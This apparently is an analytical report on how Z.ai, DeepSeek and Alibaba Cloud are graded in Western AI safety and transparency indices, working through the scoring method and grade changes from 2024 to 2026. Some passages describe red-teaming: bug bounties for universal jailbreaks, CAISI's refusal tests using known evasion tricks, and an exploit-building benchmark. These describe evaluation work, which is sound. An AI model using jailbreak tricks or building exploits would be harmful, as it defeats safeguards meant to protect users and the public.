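# Chinese AI Developers in Western AI Safety Indices: Their Grades and What Drove Them

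## The companies and the indices that graded them

An AI safety index is a public scorecard in which an outside organisation compares how AI developers handle the risks of their own models. Two of them cover Chinese companies alongside American and European ones. The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, has published its AI Safety Index since late 2024 and gives each company letter grades for safety practice. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a team led from Stanford University started in 2023, gives each developer a score out of 100 for what it discloses about its models. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud are the only Chinese developers in either index. Their marks are low, though not always the lowest. In the July 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud finished ahead of Elon Musk's xAI, and all three finished ahead of Mistral, the leading European developer.

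### Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud

Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in Beijing in 2019 under the name Zhipu AI. The company has released its GLM series of language models since 2021, and in January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to list on a stock exchange. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June 2026 (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). Overall, it performed about as well as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025.

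DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, names its models after itself and released its V4 series in April 2026. The Qwen team at Alibaba Cloud, the cloud-computing arm of the e-commerce group Alibaba, makes the Qwen models. Other developers build on them heavily. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Qwen was the largest model family on the site.

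"Open-weight" means that the developer publishes the model's parameters, so that anyone can download the model, run it and modify it. This matters for safety because a user who runs the model on their own machine can strip out its refusals, however well the developer trained them in. Most Chinese developers publish weights, but practice at the top of the range has shifted during 2026:

- DeepSeek has published the weights of its strongest V4 model, V4 Pro, including an update from August.
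- Z.ai put GLM-5.2 out under the very permissive MIT licence. With its successor it hesitated. As Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, recounts, Z.ai announced the model on 14 August but held the weights back, on the grounds that it had become better at finding security holes than planned. The weights followed on 28 August, under a more particular licence.
- Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen 3.7 Max to itself in May and then changed course with Qwen 3.8 Max, as the software developer Willison (2026) noted in a running log of Chinese releases. According to 于 (2026), in *阿里Qwen3.8-Max模型发布*, a news report from the launch on 3 August, Alibaba said it would publish the weights the following week, a first for a Max-class model.

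When the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for the latest edition of its AI Safety Index on 3 June 2026, Z.ai and DeepSeek had released the weights of their strongest models, but Alibaba had not.

### The graders

The Future of Life Institute is a campaigning organisation that describes its goal as reducing large-scale risks from technology, above all AI. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that it has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk. This outlook shows in the questions it chose for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). One of the index's six domains is "existential safety", which covers whether a company has a credible plan for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. The institute acknowledges that the leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address this. Another item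 records whether the company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Readers who find such concerns overblown will want to discount those parts. However, a panel of seven outside experts sets the grades, so the institute influences them mostly through the questions it asks and the evidence it gives the panel.

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), has a narrower purpose. It checks 100 items of disclosure, such as a model's size or the source of its training data. The team comes from two Stanford centres, the MIT Media Lab and Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. The 2025 edition scored DeepSeek and Alibaba for the first time. Both landed in the lower half of the table despite their open weights, which let others run a model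 but don't show how the developer made it.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, rates only safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere. No Chinese company is among the twelve, because none had published a framework. Zhipu AI had pledged to publish one under the Seoul commitments of May 2024, but Alibaba and DeepSeek had made no such pledge.

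SaferAI still influences the Chinese companies' grades in the AI Safety Index. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators for the index's safety-frameworks domain and drew on its evidence, but left the grading to the panel. A company with no framework is therefore left out of SaferAI's own table but judged by much the same criteria in the index.

### Frameworks, evaluations and whistleblowing

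A safety framework is a company's published document stating which severe risks it tests for, what thresholds it uses, and what it does when a model reaches one. Its core is a set of if-then rules. For example, if a model can break into a well-defended corporate network without human help, the company will not release it until outside testers have failed to get past its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues add that a framework should commit the company to pausing if it cannot put the required protections in place. Existing frameworks often fall short of that, and many use phrases such as "may consider", which leave the company free to decide at the time.

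Checking whether a model has reached such a threshold requires a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether the model could help cause severe harm, for instance with biological weapons or cyberattacks. ExploitBench, one of the tests that CAISI ran on GLM-5.2, is an example. The tester gives the model a version of V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, with a known security hole, together with the patch that closes it. The model must then build the most powerful attack it can. The test covers 41 holes, and the score is the share of milestones the model reaches across all of them, from reproducing a crash to running arbitrary code. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, whose release Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability, scored 57.2%.

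The relevant indicators in the AI Safety Index measure whether a company tests its flagship model for dangerous abilities and how openly it describes the methods it used to draw them out. A model's low score on such a test does not earn the company a good grade.

A whistleblowing policy sets out in writing how staff can report a danger or a broken promise and how the company will protect them if they do. Under a good policy, an engineer who learns that her employer released a model before finishing the tests it had promised can report this anonymously, someone independent of her managers investigates, and the company has committed not to punish her. Of the nine companies in the 2026 index, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published such a policy.

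### Documents, behaviour and governance

An index can score what a company documents, how its models behave, or how the company governs itself. A company can do well on one of these and badly on another, and much of the disagreement over the Chinese companies' grades arises because readers have different measures in mind.

In 2026 the panel graded Meta above the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud on safety frameworks but below them on current harms, the domain that covers benchmark results and real incidents. Meta got a C- for its safety framework, and reviewers praised its threat modelling. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D- because they had published no framework. For current harms, they each got a C, while Meta got a D-. One reviewer pointed to child safety failures at Meta that had led to a $375 million jury finding.

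A company may also fail to follow its own framework. Stelling and colleagues cite xAI, which committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. They also found that their ranking differed from others because they assessed only frameworks. They scored Meta one point above Google DeepMind, while the Future of Life Institute's panel has placed Google DeepMind well ahead.

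The results of behavioural tests depend a good deal on which behaviour the tester picks. When CAISI gave 30 openly malicious hacking requests to GLM-5.2, the model refused most of them, even when the testers used publicly known tricks for getting around refusals. But it refused none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it from ExploitBench, where the model works step by step as an agent and no criminal purpose is stated. On sensitive biology questions, it held back more than other Chinese models that CAISI tested, but much less than American ones.

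Governance covers who can stop a release, what the company's legal structure obliges it to do, and whether staff can safely object. Testing the model reveals nothing about these. The panel had very little information on governance at DeepSeek and Z.ai. Some members found little to evaluate, while others noted that there were also no reported cases of retaliation.

The same difficulty affects documentation, since a company that tests in private looks just like one that does not test. The Future of Life Institute, which relies mainly on public information, acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to tell apart from poor strategy and implementation. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) relays a Reuters story about a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021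 and mid-September 2026, 31 had a published safety result that the researchers could match to the model, and only nine had one at or before launch. The companies may have tested other models without publishing the results.

CAISI noted that Z.ai reported no results of its own on hacking benchmarks for GLM-5.2. Two months later, Z.ai published a table for GLM-5.3 that included ExploitBench. The figures, which Cornelißen reproduces, are 54.4 for GLM-5.3 and 24.4 for GLM-5.2. The GLM-5.2 score is close to what CAISI had measured. Z.ai therefore ran the test on the older model at some point, but in June an outsider could not have known whether it had already done so and withheld the result or had not yet run it.

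### Who is in and who is left out

Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company among the six in the first AI Safety Index. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) added DeepSeek in summer 2025, and the institute added Alibaba Cloud that December. Mistral joined in 2026, bringing the total to nine companies.

| Index | Edition | Chinese companies | Other companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | July 2026 | Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI |
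| Foundation Model Transparency Index | December 2025 | DeepSeek, Alibaba | AI21, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI, Writer, xAI |
| SaferAI's framework ratings | 2025 paper | None | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI |

The Future of Life Institute chose companies for the 2026 edition by their standing on the Arena leaderboard on 11 April and their continued investment in frontier models, with at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten that day, but the institute kept the company for one more edition, citing its sustained research towards superintelligence. DeepSeek released V4 after the selection date.

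The table omits six of the nine companies in the SemiAnalysis count: ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Moonshot, MiniMax and StepFun. It also omits 01.AI. Both MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Seoul commitments but had not published a framework when Stelling and colleagues checked.

Moonshot and Tencent are both significant developers. Tencent released the weights of Hy4 Preview, a model with 770 billion parameters, in August 2026. Moonshot had released the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, in July. In October, Willison recorded that its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had scored 55 on the intelligence index of the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 53. On capability alone, Moonshot now has as strong a claim to a place in the AI Safety Index as any of the three Chinese companies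 already in it.

The grades therefore describe three companies, not Chinese AI as a whole. It is hard to guess whether the six ungraded companies would do better or worse, because the SemiAnalysis figures combine all nine and give no separate rate for those six.

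## How the AI Safety Index turns evidence into a grade

Z.ai's overall grade in the July 2026 index, officially "Summer 2026", is a D-, based on a score of 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 4.3. Each reviewer gives Z.ai a letter grade in the domains that match their expertise. The Future of Life Institute converts the letters into numbers, averages them within each domain, and then averages the six domain scores. The institute's homepage still showed this edition at the start of December.

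### From companies to grading sheets

The Future of Life Institute chooses companies mainly by their rank on the Arena leaderboard, where users vote between pairs of anonymous answers. It kept DeepSeek in the index even though the company had no model in the top group, an exception it had also made for Meta in winter 2025. Companies do not apply, and the institute grades them even if they do not answer its survey, as it did with Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek.

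The institute's staff then gather evidence on 37 indicators in six domains:

| Domain | Indicators | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous abilities, outside testing before release, bug bounties |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, protection against fine-tuning, watermarks, privacy, incidents, military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | How the company's published framework identifies, analyses, treats and governs risks |
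| Existential safety | 4 | Plans for controlling very capable systems, internal monitoring, safety research |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure (one indicator) and whistleblowing (three) |
| Information sharing | 10 | Published model instructions, voluntary commitments, incident reporting, lobbying |

Most of the evidence is public: model cards, research papers, company policies, benchmark results and news reports. Staff prefer a company's own documents and turn to journalism for practices it has not disclosed. Five companies, including Z.ai, filled some gaps by answering the survey. All of this goes into grading sheets, which also summarise the relevant Chinese rules and comparable duties under EU and US state law.

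One of the six indicators for risk assessment, bug bounties, covers whether a company pays outsiders for finding ways to make its model misbehave, rather than for finding ordinary software bugs. The Future of Life Institute's grading sheet lists Anthropic's private programme, which pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past a model's safeguards on a whole range of questions. OpenAI offered $25,000 for one that worked on all five of its biology questions for GPT-5.5. xAI pays for conventional security flaws but excludes model behaviour. The institute found no public programme at Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud, nor at Mistral. It assigns no points to these findings; a reviewer reads the entry along with the other five and gives the whole domain one letter grade.

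The evidence on a company sometimes covers more than one model. Reviewers judged Z.ai's risk assessment on GLM-5 but saw benchmark results for GLM-5.1. For Alibaba Cloud, they judged risk assessment on Qwen 3.5 Max and saw benchmark results for a preview of Qwen 3.6 Max. A domain grade is therefore best read as a judgment of the company's practice in the first half of 2026 rather than of any one release.

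### From grading sheets to letters

Seven reviewers volunteered for the 2026 panel, according to the Future of Life Institute. They include Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Yi Zeng of Renmin University, the only member based in China. The institute picked them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. Some have long warned about catastrophic risk from AI, including David Krueger of the University of Montreal, who initiated a well-known public statement on the subject. A panel more sceptical of such risks might well have given higher grades on existential safety, but it would still have found no bug bounty at DeepSeek.

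Not every reviewer grades every domain. Each domain has its own grading scale, which describes fixed standards and does not rank the companies against each other, so in principle they could all fail. This is the scale for current harms:

| Grade | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | "No meaningful safety failures; strong resilience to adversarial attacks; negligible harm potential" |
| B | 3.0 | "Rare moderate failures; high robustness; serious harms well-controlled" |
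| C | 2.0 | "Occasional moderate failures; reasonable robustness; serious harms mostly controlled" |
| D | 1.0 | "Frequent safety failures; weak robustness; serious harms poorly controlled" |
| F | 0 | "Widespread failures; minimal or ineffective safeguards; serious harms uncontrolled" |

For risk assessment, an F means "No credible assessment; serious harm uncontrolled". If a company publishes no tests, a reviewer can fairly conclude that there is no credible assessment to read, but the missing tests are not evidence that harm is uncontrolled. The reviewer still has to choose a letter, and all three Chinese companies received an F in this domain.

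The institute sets no weights within a domain, so a reviewer who cares most about outside testing can let that decide the domain grade. Each domain counts for a sixth of the overall score regardless of how many indicators it has, which gives the indicators very unequal influence. If reviewers weighted all the indicators in a domain equally, each of the four in governance would make up about 4% of the overall score, and each of the ten in information sharing less than 2%. The three governance indicators on whistleblowing would together make up an eighth. The four indicators for safety frameworks all concern the same document, so a company that has not published one risks losing up to a sixth of its overall score.

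### Letters and numbers

The institute uses the US grade point average scale. An A+ counts as 4.3, an A as 4.0, an A- as 3.7 and a B+ as 3.3, and so on down to 1.0 for a D, 0.7 for a D- and 0 for an F.

The Future of Life Institute appears to round down when it converts an average back into a letter, so a company gets the highest letter whose value it has reached. Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+ (2.3), even though it is only 0.04 short of a B- (2.7). The domain scores published in winter 2025 fit the same rule. DeepSeek's 1.67 for current harms was a D+, just short of the 1.7 needed for a C-. The one exception, apparently a slip, is OpenAI's 2.28 in 2026, which is a C in the scorecard, consistent with rounding down, but a C+ in the text of the same document.

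Rounding down can make a small change in score look bigger than a larger one. Between winter 2025 and summer 2026, OpenAI's score fell by 0.03, from 2.31 to 2.28, which crossed a grade boundary and put a downward arrow next to its name on the scorecard. Alibaba Cloud's score fell by 0.11, from 0.98 to 0.87, but it has no arrow because both scores are a D-.

The F is the least informative letter because it covers every score below 0.7, a band roughly twice as wide as that of each letter above it. In 2026, xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33) all received an F. A company can also get an F without every reviewer failing it. Grades of F, F and C average 0.67, which is an F, while three grades of D- average 0.7, which is just enough for a D-. The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers agreed.

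### Z.ai's D- worked through

In winter 2025 the institute published domain scores as numbers. In 2026 its scorecard has a number only for the overall grade and letters for the domains. If the institute rounds down, each letter stands for a range:

| Domain | Z.ai's grade | Score is at least | Score is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | 0 | 0.7 |
| Current harms | C- | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Safety frameworks | D- | 0.7 | 1.0 |
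| Existential safety | F | 0 | 0.7 |
| Governance and accountability | F | 0 | 0.7 |
| Information sharing | D | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| **Average of the six** | | **0.57** | **1.07** |

Z.ai's six letter grades are consistent with any overall score from 0.57 to just under 1.07, which could be an F, a D- or a D. The published score is 0.88. A reader who averaged the values listed for each letter would get 0.57 and conclude that Z.ai had failed.

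In at least two of the three domains where Z.ai got an F, one or more reviewers must have given it a D- or better. For the overall score to average 0.88, the six domain scores must add up to at least 5.25. Current harms, safety frameworks and information sharing can contribute at most a little under 4.3 of that, so the three F domains must contribute more than 0.95. Each F domain can contribute less than 0.7, so at least two of them must have scored above zero.

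Alibaba Cloud received the same letters as Z.ai in five domains and a better one in governance, a D- against an F. The letters' values alone would put Alibaba Cloud ahead, 0.68 to 0.57, but the published scores put Z.ai ahead, 0.88 to 0.87. This is possible because the letters leave out fractions of a grade, and Z.ai evidently had more of them. Even if all seven reviewers graded a domain, one of them raising a single F to a D- would add nearly 0.02 to a company's overall score, and the effect would be larger with fewer reviewers. One letter from one reviewer could therefore have reversed the 0.01 lead, so it makes more sense to call the two companies tied.

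DeepSeek, however, trails both by about 0.4. Even with only three reviewers per domain, closing that gap would take ten or more such changes.

### Comparing one edition with another

The institute keeps its indicators largely stable so that readers can follow a company over time, but no two editions have used exactly the same method. The increase from six companies to nine should not affect grades as long as reviewers stick to fixed standards, but other changes could.

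For the winter 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute dropped two indicators based on one-off tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and the technology company Cisco, because it could not repeat the tests on newer models. It added a set of benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, and three indicators on voluntary commitments and statements. In 2026 it added two more indicators under current harms, one on major safety incidents and one on military use.

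The panel also changed. Sharon Li of the University of Wisconsin-Madison and Zeng joined in winter 2025. In 2026, Robert Trager of Oxford joined and Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman were no longer listed, which reduced the panel from eight members to seven. So few people grade each domain that one strict or lenient newcomer can noticeably shift the average. The winter edition required at least three reviewers for a domain score, but the 2026 description of the method gives no minimum.

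Z.ai's grade for current harms rose from 1.00, a D, to a C-, a gain of at least 0.7. Between the two grades, the domain went from seven indicators to nine, Z.ai replaced its flagship model, and the panel changed, so nobody outside the panel can say how much of the gain came from safer models.

Changes in the risk assessment grade are easier to interpret because the six indicators stayed the same. Z.ai fell from 1.50, a D+, to an F. The new panel may have contributed, but the evidence on outside testing also changed, which makes the drop easier to trust. In winter 2025, reviewers had praised Z.ai for having outsiders test its models before it used them widely in-house, and for letting those testers publish freely. For GLM-5, Z.ai told the institute in the survey that it had commissioned no outside testing before release.

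### The limits that the institute states

The Future of Life Institute cannot verify what companies claim, so it assumes that their official reports are true. It calls this a significant limitation given the stakes. The assumption favours companies that publish a lot. A developer may get credit for testing that it overstates in a model card, but it gets none for careful testing that it doesn't publish.

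The institute's admitted difficulty in telling poor transparency from poor practice matters most for companies that disclose little, such as DeepSeek.

Some practices are missing from the indicators because companies rarely disclose them. The institute gives the example of spending on cybersecurity to protect model weights from theft. This omission probably matters less for Z.ai and DeepSeek, which were giving away the weights of their strongest models, than for Alibaba Cloud. The institute adds that its focus on documents may undervalue a good safety culture, which is hard to observe from outside.

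The AI Safety Index warns that benchmarks and reported incidents probably understate the current harms of AI. Harms such as psychosis and self-harm linked to chatbots, or the loss of people's ability to think for themselves, are hard to measure and to compare between companies. The Index also acknowledges that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgement, and that letting them choose their own weights makes the grading less consistent.

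## The grades from 2024 to 2026

The highest score a Chinese company has received in the AI Safety Index is Z.ai's 1.12, a D, in winter 2025. Anthropic has come first in all four editions.

| Edition | Evidence until | Zhipu AI / Z.ai | DeepSeek | Alibaba Cloud | Best Western company | Worst Western company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 27 November 2024 | D (1.11) | – | – | Anthropic, C (2.13) | Meta, F (0.65) |
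| Summer 2025 | 24 June 2025 | F (0.62) | F (0.37) | – | Anthropic, C+ (2.64) | Meta, D (1.06) |
| Winter 2025 | 8 November 2025 | D (1.12) | D (1.02) | D- (0.98) | Anthropic, C+ (2.67) | Meta, D (1.10) |
| Summer 2026 | 3 June 2026 | D- (0.88) | F (0.47) | D- (0.87) | Anthropic, C+ (2.66) | Mistral, F (0.33) |

A dash means that the index did not yet cover the company. The Future of Life Institute had not released a fifth edition by the start of December 2026, but its 2024 and winter 2025 editions both came out in December, so the next one may come out soon.

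Except in summer 2025, the best Chinese company has always scored higher than the worst Western one, though Z.ai's lead over Meta in winter 2025 was only 0.02.

Z.ai's score fell, recovered and fell again. DeepSeek's nearly tripled between the June and November cut-off dates in 2025, then fell by more than half over the next seven months. A company's safety practices seldom change that quickly, so some of the movement probably comes from how much evidence the institute found and how strictly the panel judged it.

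### From a D to an F

In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024*, Zhipu AI came fourth of six, behind Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Its best mark was a C for "transparency and communication", the forerunner of today's information-sharing domain. Zhipu's 2.17 in that category was well above Anthropic's 1.63.

Answering the survey helped companies' grades. The institute lowered the grade by one step for companies that did not engage with the survey, and the two that answered its targeted questions, Zhipu AI and xAI, got the two highest marks in the domain. Reviewers also criticised OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, but not Zhipu AI, for lobbying against safety laws.

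Zhipu AI's score could have been higher still. The institute had planned a bonus for Zhipu AI and xAI, because it thought larger companies with stronger models should meet a higher standard, but it dropped the idea for simplicity. It said this did not affect the ranking. That holds if the bonus was a third of a grade step, or about 0.1 points, as written on the grading sheet. But one passage gives the bonus as a third of a point, which would have raised Zhipu AI from 1.11 to 1.44, above OpenAI's 1.32.

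Half a year later, Zhipu AI and the newcomer DeepSeek both failed. The institute published domain scores as numbers in 2024 but only letters in the summer 2025 scorecard:

| Domain | Zhipu AI, December 2024 | Zhipu AI, summer 2025 | DeepSeek, summer 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D+ (1.55) | F | F |
| Current harms | D+ (1.50) | D | D |
| Safety frameworks | F (0.35) | F | F |
| Existential safety | F (0.00) | F | F |
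| Governance and accountability | D (1.18) | D+ | D+ |
| Information sharing | C (2.17) | D | F |

Most of the fall in Zhipu AI's grade came from risk assessment and information sharing. For the 2024 edition, the company described a fair amount of testing, much of it in the survey. It had tested GLM-4's ability to hack and persuade, but not its ability to help with biological weapons. It had also hired a subsidiary of the internet company NetEase to run dangerous-capability tests and audit training data, and it forecast dangerous abilities before training a model. Reviewers thought this work less thorough than the leading companies' and gave it a D+. In summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did substantive testing for large-scale dangers such as bioterrorism.

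The gap between Zhipu AI's and Anthropic's scores roughly doubled between these two editions, from 1.02 to 2.02. Half of the increase came from Zhipu AI's decline and half from Anthropic's gains, almost all of which were in two domains. Anthropic rose from a C+ to an A- in governance and from a D+ to an A- in information sharing, but the institute had rewritten much of both domains. In 2024, governance had ten indicators, including the board of directors, the mission statement and the terms of service, and only one concerned whistleblowing. The 2025 list was much shorter, and three of its indicators concerned whistleblowing. Information sharing gained new indicators, including whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models. The 2024 grades are therefore a poor baseline for measuring whether Chinese companies have caught up.

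The institute qualified the two failing grades by noting that the index scores companies on self-governance and information sharing, which it described as far less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. It added that China already regulated advanced AI, so companies there relied less on rules of their own.

The next edition came with an explanation of the Chinese regulatory context, and both companies' scores rose by at least half a point. The explanation may have made reviewers more generous, but the scores fell again in the 2026 edition, which also came with it.

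### Which domains fell in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) was the first edition to cover all three Chinese companies. Each company's grades for risk assessment, governance and information sharing were lower in summer 2026.

| Domain | Z.ai, winter 2025 | Z.ai, summer 2026 | Alibaba Cloud, winter 2025 | Alibaba Cloud, summer 2026 | DeepSeek, winter 2025 | DeepSeek, summer 2026 |
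|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D+ | F | D | F | D | F |
| Current harms | D | C- | D+ | C- | D+ | D- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | D- | F | F |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D | F | D+ | D- | D | F |
| Information sharing | C- | D | D+ | D | C- | D- |
| **Overall** | **D (1.12)** | **D- (0.88)** | **D- (0.98)** | **D- (0.87)** | **D (1.02)** | **F (0.47)** |

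All three dropped to an F in risk assessment. Z.ai's grades in this domain since 2024 have been D+, F, D+ and F. It got a D+ in the two editions for which it is known to have reported work with outside testers, and an F in 2026, when it reported none for its flagship model.

However, Anthropic and OpenAI also slipped in risk assessment, from a B to a C+, even though the indicators had not changed. If the institute rounds down, Anthropic lost between 0.3 and 1.0 points in the domain, while DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud each lost between 0.3 and 1.3, so it is quite possible that neither Chinese company fell further than Anthropic. Both started just above a failing grade, so somewhat stricter grading by the panel would have been enough to fail them. Z.ai's drop is harder to explain this way, because the company started from a D+ and must have lost more than 0.6 points.

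Stricter marking may also explain the lower governance grades. Z.ai, DeepSeek and xAI all went from a D to an F in the same edition, on the same four indicators. None of the three has published a whistleblowing policy. It seems more likely that reviewers gave less benefit of the doubt where they had little evidence than that governance worsened at all three companies within seven months.

In information sharing, by contrast, Google DeepMind rose from a C to a B- and Meta from a D- to a D+ while the Chinese companies went down, so stricter grading overall can't fully explain their decline. DeepSeek's grade has been the least stable, going from an F to a C- and then to a D-. When it improved in winter 2025, the Future of Life Institute credited DeepSeek's employees with speaking more openly about the risks of advanced AI and the company with helping to set standards for managing those risks.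 In 2026 the institute listed no progress for DeepSeek.

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both rose to a C- for current harms. Alibaba Cloud also rose from an F to a D- for safety frameworks. It had not published a framework, but reviewers gave it some credit for its safety team. These two gains explain why Alibaba Cloud's overall score fell by only 0.11. DeepSeek, by contrast, fell in four domains and stayed at an F in the other two.

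### The gap to Anthropic, domain by domain

Z.ai finished 1.78 points behind Anthropic in 2026, Alibaba Cloud 1.79 and DeepSeek 2.19. The table below splits these gaps by domain, which is possible because the overall score is a plain average of the domain scores. It uses the point values of the letter grades in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 scorecard. For example, Anthropic's B for governance is worth 3.0 and Z.ai's F is worth 0, so the gap is 3.0.

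| Domain | Anthropic | Z.ai's gap | Alibaba Cloud's gap | DeepSeek's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and accountability | B (3.0) | 3.0 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Risk assessment | C+ (2.3) | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Information sharing | B+ (3.3) | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Safety frameworks | B- (2.7) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Existential safety | D+ (1.3) | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Current harms | B- (2.7) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
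| **Sum of the gaps** | | **11.9** | **11.2** | **13.9** |
| **Sum divided by six** | | **1.98** | **1.87** | **2.32** |
| **Gap between published scores** | | **1.78** | **1.79** | **2.19** |

Governance accounts for the largest share of the gap to Anthropic for Z.ai, at a quarter, and for DeepSeek, at a little over a fifth. For Alibaba Cloud, it ties for largest with risk assessment and information sharing. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, so a good deal of the gap depends on how staff can report a danger and what happens to them if they do.

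Missing safety frameworks get much attention, but they account for only about a sixth of Z.ai's gap with Anthropic and slightly more of Alibaba Cloud's. If Z.ai published a framework as good as Anthropic's and nothing else changed, its overall score would rise by about a third of a point, from 0.88 to 1.21, which is a D. Matching Anthropic on governance instead would raise it by half a point, to a D+. Frameworks are the second-largest part of DeepSeek's gap, because it did not get the small credit that lifted the other two companies to a D-.

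A framework would probably help in other domains too. The Future of Life Institute notes in its findings on risk assessment that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind run their dangerous-capability evaluations in connection with their frameworks. A company that commits in writing to testing for biological or hacking risks has a reason to run the tests and report the results. The full effect could therefore be larger than the direct effect of a third of a point.

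Current harms, the domain closest to how the models behave, makes up only 8% of Z.ai's gap and 9% of Alibaba Cloud's. If Z.ai's models and incident handling were as good as Anthropic's, its overall score would rise by less than 0.2. DeepSeek is the exception. Its gap in this domain is twice as large, at 2.0, and its smallest gap is in existential safety instead.

The current harms domain covers watermarks, privacy and military use as well as models' answers, so a small gap there does not mean that the models are nearly as safe. Reviewers criticised Anthropic for what one of them called its "questionable military engagements", and any points it lost for this narrowed the gap with Z.ai without making GLM-5 any safer.

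Z.ai's shortfall in existential safety looks small only because Anthropic got just a D+ there. Measured against an A rather than Anthropic's grades, Z.ai would fall short by 4.0 points each in existential safety, governance and risk assessment. Its smallest shortfall would still be in current harms, at 2.3 points.

In winter 2025 the institute advised Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek to improve their models' results on safety benchmarks and to publish frameworks and whistleblowing policies. By 2026 it had dropped the benchmark advice and gave all three the same recommendations, word for word: publish a full safety framework and governance structure, go beyond deferring to regulators, and set up a whistleblowing policy. This advice fits the gaps at Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud well, but is less suited to DeepSeek because the panel had just lowered DeepSeek's grade for current harms to a D-.

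### How far to trust the split

The letter values overstate the gaps, as the last two rows of the table show, mainly because they count every F as 0.

If the institute rounds down, each gap has a range. Z.ai's gap is between 2.3 and 3.3 in governance and between 1.7 and 2.3 in safety frameworks, so the governance gap is larger whatever the hidden decimals are. It is likely the largest of all six domains, but not certainly, because the gaps in risk assessment and information sharing could each be as large as 2.7. The smallest gap could be in either current harms (0.7 to 1.3) or existential safety (0.6 to 1.7), because their ranges overlap.

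A somewhat better estimate uses the midpoint of the range for every letter except F, and divides the rest of Z.ai's published score equally among its three F domains. Z.ai's gap is then about 2.7 in governance, 2.4 in information sharing, 2.0 in both risk assessment and safety frameworks, and 1.0 in both existential safety and current harms. Governance still has the largest gap and safety frameworks are still in the middle, but risk assessment is no longer tied for second.

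By the same estimate, DeepSeek still has its largest gap in governance, at 2.9, followed by information sharing and safety frameworks, both at about 2.6. Alibaba Cloud's three largest gaps are within about 0.1 of each other, so singling one out makes little sense.

The order is also recent. Applied to the winter 2025 grades, the letter values give totals within 0.02 of the published gaps, but a different picture:

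| Domain | Z.ai's gap | Alibaba Cloud's gap | DeepSeek's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Risk assessment | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Governance and accountability | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Safety frameworks | 1.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Current harms | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Existential safety | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

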